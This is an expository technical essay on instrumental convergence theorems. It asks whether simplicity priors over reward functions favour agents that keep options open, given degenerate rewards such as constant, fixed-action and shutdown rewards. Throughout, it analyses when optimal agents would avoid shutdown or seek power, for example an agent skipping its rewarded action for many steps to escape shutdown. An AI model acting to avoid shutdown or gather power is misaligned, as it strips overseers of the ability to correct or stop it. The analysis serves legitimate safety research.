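# Degenerate and trivially satisfiable rewards among the simplest reward functions

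## Reward functions, options and simplicity priors

Decision theorists and artificial intelligence researchers often represent an agent's goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. The agent then acts to collect as much reward as it can. Agents with very different reward functions may still behave alike, because money, time and continued existence help with most projects. This idea, that certain intermediate aims serve a wide range of final goals, is called instrumental convergence. Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown are two standard examples of such aims.

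There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about "most" of them needs a rule for how much each one counts. Some arguments weight all possible assignments of rewards equally. Others give simple goals more weight than complicated ones, which sounds more realistic. But the simplest reward functions include odd ones, such as the same reward everywhere, a reward for repeating one action, or a reward for staying in a shutdown state. At first sight, an agent with any of these has no use for options.

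Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that are often both called instrumental convergence. The first is that an intermediate aim would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue that aim. Theorems in this area bear mainly on the first claim, because they show which actions serve which reward functions but not which reward functions agents will have.

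*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists four papers with such theorems, published between 2016 and 2023. Most of them build on the Markov decision process model that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) set out in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

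A reward function R gives a number R(s) to each state s, or a number R(s, a) to each pair of a state and an action. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each situation. There are two usual ways to score a policy:

- Discounted reward is the sum R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through and the discount rate γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A γ near 0 makes the agent short-sighted.
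- Average reward is the mean reward per step in the limit of infinitely many steps. Any finite opening stretch washes out, and only the long run matters.

A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. Several policies can be optimal at once, which is important for some of the simplest reward functions.

An absorbing state is one that the agent can never leave. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as an absorbing state. Turner and colleagues call such states "terminal states" and distinguish them from states where the agent can stay but could also leave, as when a robot idles in the middle of a room.

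### The four-ending example

A small decision problem is enough to show how the theorems work. It has six states and three actions.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to X | go to H | go to H |
| H (hub) | go to A | go to B | go to C |
| X, A, B, C | stay | stay | stay |

X represents shutdown. X, A, B and C are all absorbing, so the problem has four endings. We call this the four-ending example and assume that the agent maximises average reward unless otherwise stated.

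After at most two moves, the agent stays in one ending forever. Its average reward is the reward of that ending, and the rewards of the start and of H don't affect it. At the start, the agent should therefore go to H if the largest of R(A), R(B) and R(C) is greater than R(X), and shut down if R(X) is greater.

Going to H is what "gaining options" means here, since H leaves three different outcomes within reach and X leaves one. Turner and colleagues have a numerical measure for this, which they write POWER. For a state s and a probability distribution over reward functions it is

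POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the expected value of [V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V(s, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent can earn starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, over which the agent has no control. The factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Then X has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. H has a POWER of 3/4, the expected value of the best of three draws.

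It is not true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment where one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first move is optimal with probability 1/3. The higher-power state gives access to three endings and the lower-power state to two of those three, so for most rewards the higher-power state is a detour. This complication does not arise in the four-ending example, because X and H share no endings.

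### Independent rewards

The simplest version of the result assumes that the rewards for the four endings are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each ending is equally likely to be best. Three of the four lie beyond H, so going to H is best with probability 3/4 and shutting down with probability 1/4. These probabilities don't depend on the shape of the distribution. With a hundred endings beyond H, the probability that shutting down is best would fall to 1/101.

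(The 3/4 here is a probability, and only by coincidence does it equal the POWER of H under the uniform distribution.)

Discounting weakens the effect without reversing it, at least for uniform rewards. Let M be the largest of R(A), R(B) and R(C). A discounting agent prefers H when R(X) is less than (1 − γ)R(H) + γM, because it spends one step in H before it reaches an ending. If all rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that R(X) falls below a given number in that range equals that number. The probability that the agent prefers H is therefore the expected value of the right-hand side, (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. This probability is 1/2 when γ is 0, so a completely short-sighted agent is equally likely to prefer either move, and it rises towards 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

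Independence is a strong assumption, though. Real goals do not assign rewards at random, and someone who suspects that the agent's goal rewards being in X should expect the agent to go to X. Turner and colleagues grant that the answer to "what do optimal policies tend to do?" seems to depend on prior beliefs about the reward function. Their main theorems are an attempt at an answer that does not depend on those beliefs.

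### Rearranged rewards

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can get by swapping which states get which rewards. The theorem compares members of one orbit with each other and requires no probability distribution.

The proof for the four-ending example swaps the rewards of X and A. If X was strictly the best ending under a reward function, A now holds the top reward, so going to H is strictly better. Repeating the swap restores the original, so the swap always turns different reward functions into different reward functions. Each member of the orbit that favours X therefore has its own partner that favours H, and those favouring X cannot outnumber those favouring H. The remaining members are ties, so for every reward function, H is at least as good as X under at least half of its rearrangements.

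Turner and colleagues prove this for a much wider class of environments. Their general theorem requires a symmetry, in which the set of long-run outcomes available one way contains a copy of the set available the other way, obtained by swapping pairs of states. A corollary applies the theorem to shutdown. If an agent maximises average reward and can reach other places to settle, then for most reward functions in each orbit it is optimal, allowing for ties, to end up somewhere other than a given terminal state.

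In the four-ending case, "at least half" can be raised, because X could also be swapped with B or with C. The three swaps give three different partners, whose best endings are A, B and C respectively. Turner and Tadepalli generalize this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They show that if the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, the larger set does at least as well under at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. Here n is 3, so the bound is 3/4, the same figure as before but without the lottery.

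The following counts illustrate this for some sets of rewards. The rewards of the start and of H are fixed because they do not affect the average.

| Rewards dealt to X, A, B, C | Different rearrangements | X strictly better | H strictly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2, 0 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

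The theorem correctly counts a tie as a case where H is at least as good as X, but a tie gives an agent no reason to go to H rather than X. Ties make up more of the theorem's majority when a reward function repeats its top value more often.

The result also depends little on rationality. Turner and Tadepalli show that it holds for agents that choose better outcomes only with higher probability, agents that accept anything above a threshold, and even agents that minimise reward. For an agent that minimises reward, the worst outcome lies beyond H in three quarters of the arrangements of four distinct rewards. The tendency arises because there are more outcomes on one side of the choice than the other, and because the agent's decisions change correspondingly when the rewards are rearranged.

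Counting the members of an orbit treats them all as equally important, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be likelier than others to be the goal someone specifies. Thorstad objects more sharply that an agent maximises its own rewards, not rearrangements of them, so an agent that most values X will shut down, no matter how many agents with permuted versions of its rewards would not. The count tells us about likely agents only if we have reason to think that the agent could easily have had one of the rearranged goals instead.

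Thorstad's second objection concerns what counts as one state. The single shutdown state could be replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state represents something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would enter it. In the four-ending example, if X led to five sheep-counting endings instead of being an ending itself, H would be best with probability 3/8, assuming independent rewards. One response is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would make it an easy safety measure. Another is that any sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them about equally. The second response seems right, but it replaces counting states with an assumption that plausible reward functions treat similar states alike.

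### Description length and simplicity priors

A simplicity prior makes such an assumption precise. For a fixed general-purpose programming language, the description length K of a reward function is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes a state (or a state and an action) as input and returns the reward. Giving unrelated rewards to a thousand sheep-counting states takes a longer program than giving them all the same reward, because the program has to store a thousand numbers instead of one.

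A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that gives a reward function of description length K bits a weight of about 2^−K. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a function that takes 30 bits to describe gets about a millionth of the weight of one that takes 10. 2^−K is also the chance of producing a particular K-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. If no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to no more than 1 and can be scaled to add up to exactly 1. The prior weight of a class of reward functions is the sum of its members' scaled weights.

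The description length K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This difference hardly matters for long descriptions, but it can change the weight of a function only a few bits long by a large factor.

A prior over reward functions must favour some over others, because infinitely many reward functions have programs and no probability distribution can give them all equal weight. Favouring short descriptions applies the old preference for simple hypotheses to hypotheses about what an agent wants. It also suits the reward functions people specify. Turner and Tadepalli observe that these are often far more compact than the typical reward function, which would look like random noise to a human. In a video game, a designer might give a fixed reward for each key, sword,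 torch or amulet the player holds, which takes four numbers, while an arbitrary reward function needs one for every possible screen. Turner and Tadepalli add that such regularities make it easier to train a competent policy. These reasons don't establish that 2^−K is the right rate of decline. A prior is a starting point for someone who knows little about the agent, and evidence about how the agent came to have its goal should override it.

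Compactness does not by itself remove the tendency to favour options. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first room contains a key, and the other kinds of item are elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli rearrange the four item values instead of the rewards of individual screens, and find that at least three times as many arrangements favour leaving the room as favour staying. But they still count each arrangement equally, which a simplicity prior need not do.

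The orbit theorem covers probability distributions over reward functions as well as single reward functions, so it applies to a simplicity prior. At least half of the rearranged versions of the prior make H at least as likely to be optimal as X. But the actual simplicity prior is just one of those versions, and the theorem doesn't rule out that it is in the minority, since "X" may be easier to describe than "A". A distribution with independent and identically distributed rewards is always in the majority, because rearranging it changes nothing and it is therefore the only member of its orbit. Turner has a separate result that gives a lower bound on the weight a simplicity prior assigns to option-favouring rewards.

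It therefore matters which reward functions have the shortest descriptions, and the obvious candidates are degenerate or trivially satisfiable. "Always 0" is about as short as a program can be. It is a trivial reward, under which every policy does equally well. "1 for taking action 1, otherwise 0" is a fixed-action reward, which gives reward for one particular action whatever the state. Turner and colleagues' theorem does not directly cover it, because the theorem deals with rewards for states, not actions. "1 in X, otherwise 0" is a shutdown reward, which rewards only entering, or being in, the state that represents shutdown. In the four-ending example, it makes going to X the only optimal choice.

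Here, "degenerate rewards" refers collectively to trivial, fixed-action and shutdown rewards. Turner and colleagues use "degenerate distribution" for something different, a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one reward function, as when an observer knows the agent's goal exactly. That reward function can be arbitrarily complex.

A simplicity prior gives the largest individual weights to the shortest rules, and rules like these three are among the shortest. Anyone who argues that simple goals favour gaining options therefore has to show that degenerate rewards are less neutral about options than they look, that their combined weight is small, or that they can be excluded without assuming the conclusion.

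## Constant rewards and other rewards that rank nothing

A reward function guides an agent only by scoring some policies above others, which a constant reward does not do. If every state gives reward c, the discounted total is c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) under any policy, and the average reward is c. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward function trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected reward. Here the set is every policy available to the agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same definition and note that the zero reward is not the only trivial one.

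Whether a reward function is trivial depends on the environment, the starting state and how rewards are combined over time. In the four-ending example with average reward, a reward function is trivial exactly when X, A, B and C all give the same reward. The start and H could have different rewards, such as 7 and −3, and the reward function would still be trivial.

Discounting changes the condition, because an agent that goes to H spends a step there. For every policy to tie, A, B and C must have the same reward a, and X must have a reward of (1 − γ)R(H) + γa. For example, if γ is 0.9, the rewards could be 0 for the start and H, 9 for X, and 10 each for A, B and C. Going to X is then worth 0.9 × 9/0.1 = 81, and going through H is worth 0.81 × 10/0.1 = 81, so every policy ties even though the rewards seem to favor avoiding shutdown. If the agent is certain to have this reward function, the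 POWER of X is 9 and that of H is 10, because the measure subtracts the reward for the current state. One state can therefore have more POWER than another even when the agent has no reason to prefer either.

### Shaping terms

People who train agents by reward sometimes add small extra rewards as hints, such as a bonus for getting closer to an exit. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a form of hint that never changes which policies are optimal. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, analyse it in detail. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns

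F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T moves, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If Φ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to 0 as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose s₀, so every policy earns the same total. Adding F to another reward function therefore doesn't change how that function ranks policies, and an agent rewarded only by F has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

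Such a function can look very much like a goal. In the four-ending example with γ = 0.9, let Φ be 100 in A and 0 everywhere else. Moving from H to A then gives a reward of 90, and each further step in A gives a reward of −10. Discounted to the start, the reward for entering A is 0.9 × 90 = 81 and the endless penalties total 10 × 0.81/0.1 = 81. They cancel, so A is worth exactly as much as X. Constant rewards belong to the same family, since a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state gives F = c. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual moves around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but that no policy can raise its total by looping.

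Jenner and colleagues also prove a converse. If all infinite paths from any given state earn the same discounted total, the reward function is a shaping term for some bounded potential. The potential Φ(s) is the negative of the discounted total earned from s.

The cancellation requires the right scoring rule. An agent that maximises average reward would ignore the one-off reward for entering A and avoid the penalty of 10 per step. For average reward, the form that cancels is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because its total over T moves is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which averages out to 0. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that where episodes can end, the potential must be 0 in terminal states. In such settings, even a constant reward can make the length of the episode matter.

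### Rewards the agent cannot affect

Suppose we add a seventh state, Z, that no action leads to, to the four-ending example. The reward "1 in Z, otherwise 0" is not constant, but every policy earns 0. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call changing the rewards of a chosen set of moves at will "masking". They prove that two discounted reward functions give every possible path from the start the same total exactly when they differ only by masking of unreachable moves and shaping with a potential of 0 at the start. So when nothing in the environment is random, masks and shaping terms account for every trivial reward.

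When outcomes are random, rewards can also cancel out on average. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward function could give 1 for reaching the first and −1 for reaching the second, so the action's expected reward is 0. If all other rewards are 0, every policy has the same expected return, although some paths have higher returns than others.

Which states are unreachable depends on where the agent is. The shutdown reward "1 in X, otherwise 0" makes X the only optimal choice at the start, but it is trivial for an agent already at H, because no path leads from H to X. Every state-based reward function is trivial for an agent already in X.

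A reward can also be trivial because it is already at its maximum in every outcome the agent can reach. "1 while the Moon exists, otherwise 0" would be an example if nothing the agent did could affect the Moon. A maximiser would treat such a goal the same as one it could never achieve, since the two rewards differ only by a constant across the reachable outcomes. But the maximum has to be completely safe. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a comet will destroy the Moon, and an agent with more resources could deflect it, the outcomes are no longer tied and a perfect maximiser has a use for resources. It is easy to stipulate that a goal is secure in a small formal model, but such goals are harder to find in the real world.

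A trivial reward ranks all policies equally, which is a stronger condition than being easy to satisfy. Under average reward, "1 in every ending except B" is easy to satisfy but not trivial, because a policy that ends in B does worse than the others. Triviality can also depend on discounting. "1 in A, B, C and X, otherwise 0" is trivial under average reward, but a discounting agent with γ = 0.9 gets 9 by going to X and 8.1 by going through H, so it strictly prefers shutdown.

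### Complete indifference

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, an agent that is indifferent between everything has coherent preferences. The theory concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are transitive, that no outcome is infinitely better than another, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which of the two it prefers. An agent that meets these conditions acts as if it maximises the expected value of a utility function. Its preferences determine this function up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

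An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries meets every condition. Its utility function must be constant, because two outcomes with different utilities would give the agent a strict preference. Any constant will do, so "always 0" and "always 1000" represent the same preferences, even though one may take a longer program to write.

Skalse and colleagues apply the theory by treating the total reward along a path as its utility. Complete indifference requires every possible path to earn the same total. Constants and shaping terms meet this condition, but the fair gamble does not, because its agent prefers heads but cannot make heads more likely. If the agent gained an action that rigs the coin, its reward function would no longer be trivial. The same is true of "1 in Z" if a route to Z opens. These agents gain nothing from the options in the model but could gain from options outside it,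 whereas an agent with a constant reward would gain nothing from any new ability.

### Probability zero and positive weight

If rewards are drawn independently from continuous distributions, the probability of a trivial reward function is zero. In the four-ending example, a state-based reward function consists of six numbers, and it is trivial under average reward only if they satisfy three equations: R(X) = R(A), R(A) = R(B) and R(B) = R(C). The solutions form a three-dimensional subspace, which has no volume in the six-dimensional space, just as a line has no area. Skalse and colleagues use the same idea in a proof about reward hacking, where they state that the trivial rewards form a subspace with at least two fewer dimensions than the whole space. With only two policies to compare, a single equation removes one dimension, so "at least one fewer" is the safer claim, and it still gives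 a probability of zero.

The probability of zero depends on having a continuum of possible rewards. If each ending independently gives one of k equally likely rewards, all four match with probability 1/k³, which is 1/8 for two possible rewards and one in a million for a hundred. The probability also depends on drawing the four rewards separately. If one random draw set all four, every reward function would be trivial under average reward.

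A simplicity prior, by contrast, gives a positive weight to every reward function that has a program, and it gives "always 0" one of the largest weights because its program is among the shortest. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) relies on this simplicity. In the paper, an explanation of behaviour pairs a reward function with a planner, a rule that turns rewards into a policy. One can always pair the zero reward with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward, and such degenerate pairs come close to the lowest complexity that any explanation of the behaviour can have.

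### Counting ties

Whether most reward functions favour H can depend on how we treat ties. A constant reward favours both H and X if "favour" means that one is at least as good as the other, but favours neither if it means that one is strictly better.

Turner and colleagues use both conventions. They define the probability that an action is optimal as the probability that some optimal policy takes it, so a constant reward counts towards every action and the probabilities can add up to more than 1. Within an orbit, they compare the number of members that strictly favour one side with the number that strictly favour the other.

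The difference is large when rewards take few values. Suppose each ending pays either 0 or 1, which gives sixteen reward functions under average reward:

| | H | X |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the other move | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Strictly better | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Eight of the sixteen rewards produce a tie at the first move, but only two of these are trivial. One of the other six gives 1 in X and A and 0 elsewhere. Under this reward, the agent loses nothing by shutting down, but once at H it strictly prefers A to B.

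A prior that gives constants a lot of weight has a similar effect. Suppose constants have 40 per cent of the weight and independent continuous rewards have the rest. H is at least as good as X with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.85, and X is at least as good as H with probability 0.55. H is strictly better with probability 0.45, and X with probability 0.15. H leads by 0.30 either way, because ties add the same amount to both sides. But the claim that "most" reward functions favour H is true only if ties count in H's favour.

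The orbit theorem gives no reason to expect either move under a constant reward. Rearranging a constant reward gives the same reward, so its orbit has one member, and the swap that turns X-favouring rewards into H-favouring ones leaves it unchanged. The theorem still holds, but it compares 0 members that strictly favour H with 0 that strictly favour X.

Other trivial rewards can have larger orbits. The orbit of "1 in Z, otherwise 0" has seven versions, each rewarding a different state. Under average reward, three of them favour H (those that reward A, B or C), one favours X, and three rank nothing. An agent rewarded only in Z is as indifferent as one with a constant reward, even though most versions of its reward function that rank anything favour options.

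### Indifference and inaction

How an agent with a constant reward behaves depends on how it breaks ties. A constant reward doesn't imply that the agent will sit still or let itself be switched off. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that an agent with zero reward may behave arbitrarily, even exactly like an agent with a real goal.

In the four-ending example, an agent that picks one of the three actions at random goes to H with probability 2/3, because two of the actions lead there. The probability is 1/2 if it picks at random between the two next states, and 3/4 if it picks one of the four endings at random and then heads for it. An agent that breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered action would shut down. Making the agent prefer to do nothing would require a nontrivial reward, such as a small penalty for each movement.

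An agent that chooses at random does not reliably keep its options open. Suppose it faces ten chances in a row to shut down and avoids shutdown at each one with probability 2/3. It gets through all ten with probability (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 per cent. An agent that strictly preferred to stay running would avoid shutdown every time. A constant reward therefore gives no reason to predict that the agent will persistently avoid shutdown, and no assurance that it will shut down when given the chance.

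### Adding a little noise

One argument for setting constant rewards aside is that even tiny random changes to them remove the agent's indifference. If we add independent random amounts to the rewards of the four endings, all drawn from the same continuous distribution, H is best under average reward with probability 3/4, as with independent rewards of any size. This holds whether the noise has a size of 1 or a billionth, because multiplying every difference by the same positive number doesn't change an expected-utility maximiser's preferences.

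This is a reason to doubt that an agent trained or built to have a constant goal would be perfectly indifferent. Small errors would be enough to give it preferences, and a perfect maximiser would act on them. But the preferences would be weak. If the noise is uniform between 0 and ε, the best ending beyond H beats X by only ε/4 on average, so a slightly larger penalty for going to H would usually reverse the choice. The jump to 3/4 also disappears for agents that maximise less exactly. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's advantage. As the noise shrinks, the agent's chance of going to H returns smoothly to 2/3, the figure for random choice.

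The 3/4 also depends on the noise. If A, B and C shared one random amount and X had another, H would be best with probability 1/2. Other kinds of error can favor particular states. For example, the shaping term that gives 90 for entering A and then subtracts 10 per step cancels at a discount rate of 0.9. At a rate of 0.85, going to A is worth about 28, so the agent strictly prefers H to X. At 0.95, it is worth −95, and the agent is indifferent between X, B and C. Because the tie is fragile, a small change can break it, but we can't say which way without knowing what the change is.

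A simplicity prior strongly favours an exactly constant reward over constants with noise added. Specifying a random amount to b bits for each of the four endings adds about 4b bits to the description, so each noisy constant has about 2^−4b times the weight it would have without those bits. There are 2^4b such noise patterns, so adding their weights together cancels this reduction. But the description also needs code that assigns the amounts to the endings. If that code takes 20 bits, all these noisy constants together have about a millionth of the weight of the exact constant. Someone who relies on noise to dismiss constants therefore needs evidence that agents acquire their goals by a noisy process.

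## Rewards for repeating one action

A fixed-action reward gives 1 for a particular action k in every state and 0 for any other action, so R(s, a) = 1 if a = k, and 0 if not. The program for this reward compares its second input with a fixed number, so it is nearly as short as "always 0". Unlike a constant reward, it ranks policies, because an agent that always takes action k gets the maximum reward and one that never takes it gets none. But the reward does not seem to depend on where actions lead, so an agent with this reward seems to have no use for options.

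### The twitching robot

The best-known agent of this kind is a robot that only twitches. Rohin Shah (2018) uses it in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* to argue that maximising expected utility does not imply pursuing goals in the world and gathering resources for them, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah is replying to people who conclude that a very intelligent agent will maximise expected utility, and therefore that it will pursue such goals. They rely on coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose choices violate expected utility theory does worse than it could by its own standards.

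A history h is the full record of what an agent has observed and done. For any policy, Shah defines U(h, a) as 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, and any other agent earns less. Shah applies this to the twitching robot, to an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and to an agent that follows a randomly generated list with one action for each history. All of these agents maximise expected utility, though none of them seems to have a goal.

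Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for reward functions in Markov decision processes. For a given policy, their reward function gives a reward of 0 for any action the policy might take in the current state and −1 for any other action. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use a related construction to show that a suitable reward function exists in principle for well-behaved agents. They reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of histories in which it behaves acceptably.

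These constructions show that every behaviour maximises some utility function U, but not that U is simple, because U contains a copy of the policy. With three actions, each random choice takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to store, so a list of a thousand takes about 1,585 bits. For the robot that repeats one action, U is just the fixed-action reward, which takes a few bits. A simplicity prior therefore gives a lot of weight to that reward and negligible weight to the utility function for any particular random list.

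However, Shah starts with the robot's behaviour and adds the utility function afterwards as a description. In the comments on his post, he settled on a robot in which a random number generator drives some motors. If that robot breaks down and stops moving, he wrote, it must have been maximising a utility function that assigned 1 to breaking down at that moment. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) likewise distinguishes the robot from one that maximises the probability of twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible could be a threat, perhaps because it would acquire resources.

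A simplicity prior over reward functions works in the opposite direction, from a goal to the best policy for that goal. We therefore can't infer from Shah's robot that an agent with a fixed-action reward would just twitch. Whether it would depends on the environment, especially on what happens to the reward after shutdown.

### If actions still count after shutdown

In the four-ending example, the agent formally still has three actions in X, but they all leave it in X. Suppose the agent continues to receive rewards for taking them.

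Average reward is the case in which a fixed-action reward is neutral about options. The agent can earn 1 per step in any ending by repeating action k there, and the first two moves do not affect the long-run average. The agent is therefore indifferent between X and H. Its reward is still not trivial, since a policy that repeats some other action averages 0.

Discounting breaks the tie. The agent gets the largest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), only by taking action k at every step, including the first. If k is 1, the first step leads to X, so the agent shuts down. Going to H would require action 2 or 3 at the start, which would forfeit the first reward and reduce the total to γ/(1 − γ). If k is 2 or 3, the agent goes to H, because going to X would forfeit the first reward. The difference between the totals is exactly 1 in each case, for any γ.

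Two of the three fixed-action rewards favour H, but only because two of the three actions at the start lead there. If we changed the start so that actions 1 and 2 led to X and only action 3 led to H, two of the three rewards would favour X, even though H would still lead to three endings and X to one.

The preference is also weak for a patient agent. At γ = 0.99, one missed reward is 1 per cent of the maximum total of 100, so a small extra reward for either ending could reverse the choice.

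### If nothing counts after shutdown

Now suppose X gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. This better fits a machine that is switched off, since it takes no actions.

Under average reward, every fixed-action reward now favours H. The agent averages 0 in X, but it can go to A, B or C and repeat the rewarded action there for an average of 1. This includes the reward for action 1, although the agent must first take a different action to avoid shutdown.

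With discounting, the reward for action 1 involves a trade-off. Going to X earns 1 for the first action and nothing afterwards. Going to H earns nothing for the first action, and then γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). The agent prefers H if

γ/(1 − γ) > 1, or γ > 1/2.

At γ = 0.9, H is worth 9 and X is worth 1. At γ = 0.4, H is worth only about 0.67, so the agent shuts down. Under the rewards for actions 2 and 3, H is better at every discount rate, because the first step towards H gives a reward of 1 and going to X gives none.

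| Reward | Actions count in X, average | Actions count in X, discounted | Nothing counts in X, average | Nothing counts in X, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | tie | X | H | H if γ > 1/2, X if γ < 1/2 |
| Action 2 or 3 | tie | H | H | H |

A patient agent would accept a much longer detour. If avoiding shutdown takes n steps without the rewarded action, after which the agent can repeat it forever, the detour is worth γⁿ/(1 − γ). This exceeds 1 for detours of up to 21 steps at γ = 0.9, and up to 458 steps at γ = 0.99. An agent rewarded only for twitching could therefore go a long time without twitching to avoid being shut down.

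The zero point of the reward also matters. Suppose X gives a reward of c per step regardless of the action. With the reward for action 1, going to X has value 1 + γc/(1 − γ), so H is better if γ > 1/(2 − c). This threshold rises from 1/2 when c is 0 to 1 when c is 1, so no discount rate is high enough when c is 1. For example, Skalse and colleagues' scale gives 0 for the chosen action and −1 for the others. If X gives 0 on that scale, shutting down is as good per step as taking the chosen action. Adding 1 to all the rewards gives the case c = 1, so the two options again tie under average reward and, if the chosen action is action 1, the agent shuts down under discounting.

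The same issue came up in the comments on Shah's post. One of Leike's co-authors pointed out that Shah's U rewards each matching action separately, so an agent might deviate from the policy now to avoid a terminal state and get more reward later. In the four-ending example with γ = 0.9, suppose the policy is "always take action 1" and actions in X earn no reward. Under U, following the policy earns a total of 1 and deviating through H earns 9, so U does not make the policy optimal. Leike and colleagues' version avoids this because a single deviation permanently removes the agent's history from the approved set, which makes all later rewards 0. Shah accepted the correction. He had assumed an infinite horizon with no terminal states, where either construction works.

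Another commenter suggested rewarding each twitch, with the reward shrinking by a factor of three at each step. A twitch now is worth 1 and all later twitches together are worth 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1/2, so the agent never gives up a twitch to secure future ones. This is a discount rate of 1/3, below the threshold of 1/2.

Whether a simplicity prior favours continued reward after shutdown depends on the model of the environment, not just the length of the reward function. If the environment lists three actions in the shutdown state X, the shortest program is "1 if a = k", which keeps giving reward there. A program that stops the reward in X needs a few more bits because it also has to recognise X. But if the agent's history ends at shutdown, the short program never runs again, so the reward stops without any extra bits.

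### Utility functions over whole histories

Fixed-action rewards are a small subset of the utility functions that can depend on everything the agent has seen and done. In 2021, Turner extended the orbit argument from rewards for states to utility functions over histories, and found that the result depends on whether a history includes actions.

In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on what it sees. Dying leads to one sequence of observations, while flipping the second pixel on the first move leaves 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, possible sequences. If utility depends only on observations, surviving is at least as good as dying under at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 rearrangements of any utility function.

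If utility also depends on actions, the tendency disappears. The dead agent can still go through 10^196 different sequences of useless actions, and each counts as a separate history, so both first moves lead to equally many histories. The swapping argument then works in both directions, so as many rearrangements strictly favour dying as strictly favour surviving. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for such utility functions tends to look like random twitching.

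The four-ending example has the same pattern. Suppose the agent makes ten moves. We assign a random reward to each ending in the first row and an independent random utility to each possible history in the other rows.

| Utility depends on | Possibilities through X | Possibilities through H | Probability that H is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Observations | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
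| Observations and actions | 3⁹ = 19,683 | 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 | 2/3 |
| Observations, and actions until shutdown | 1 | 39,366 | 39,366/39,367 |

The 2/3 in the third row comes from the two actions that lead to H, not the three endings beyond it. If we replaced A, B and C with hubs that each led to three endings, nine endings would lie beyond H. The probability in the first row would rise to 9/10, but the one in the third row would stay at 2/3.

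Turner's result is correct for the histories he defines, but it depends on counting the actions of an agent that has shut down. In the last row, those actions no longer create new histories, and nearly every random utility function favours H.

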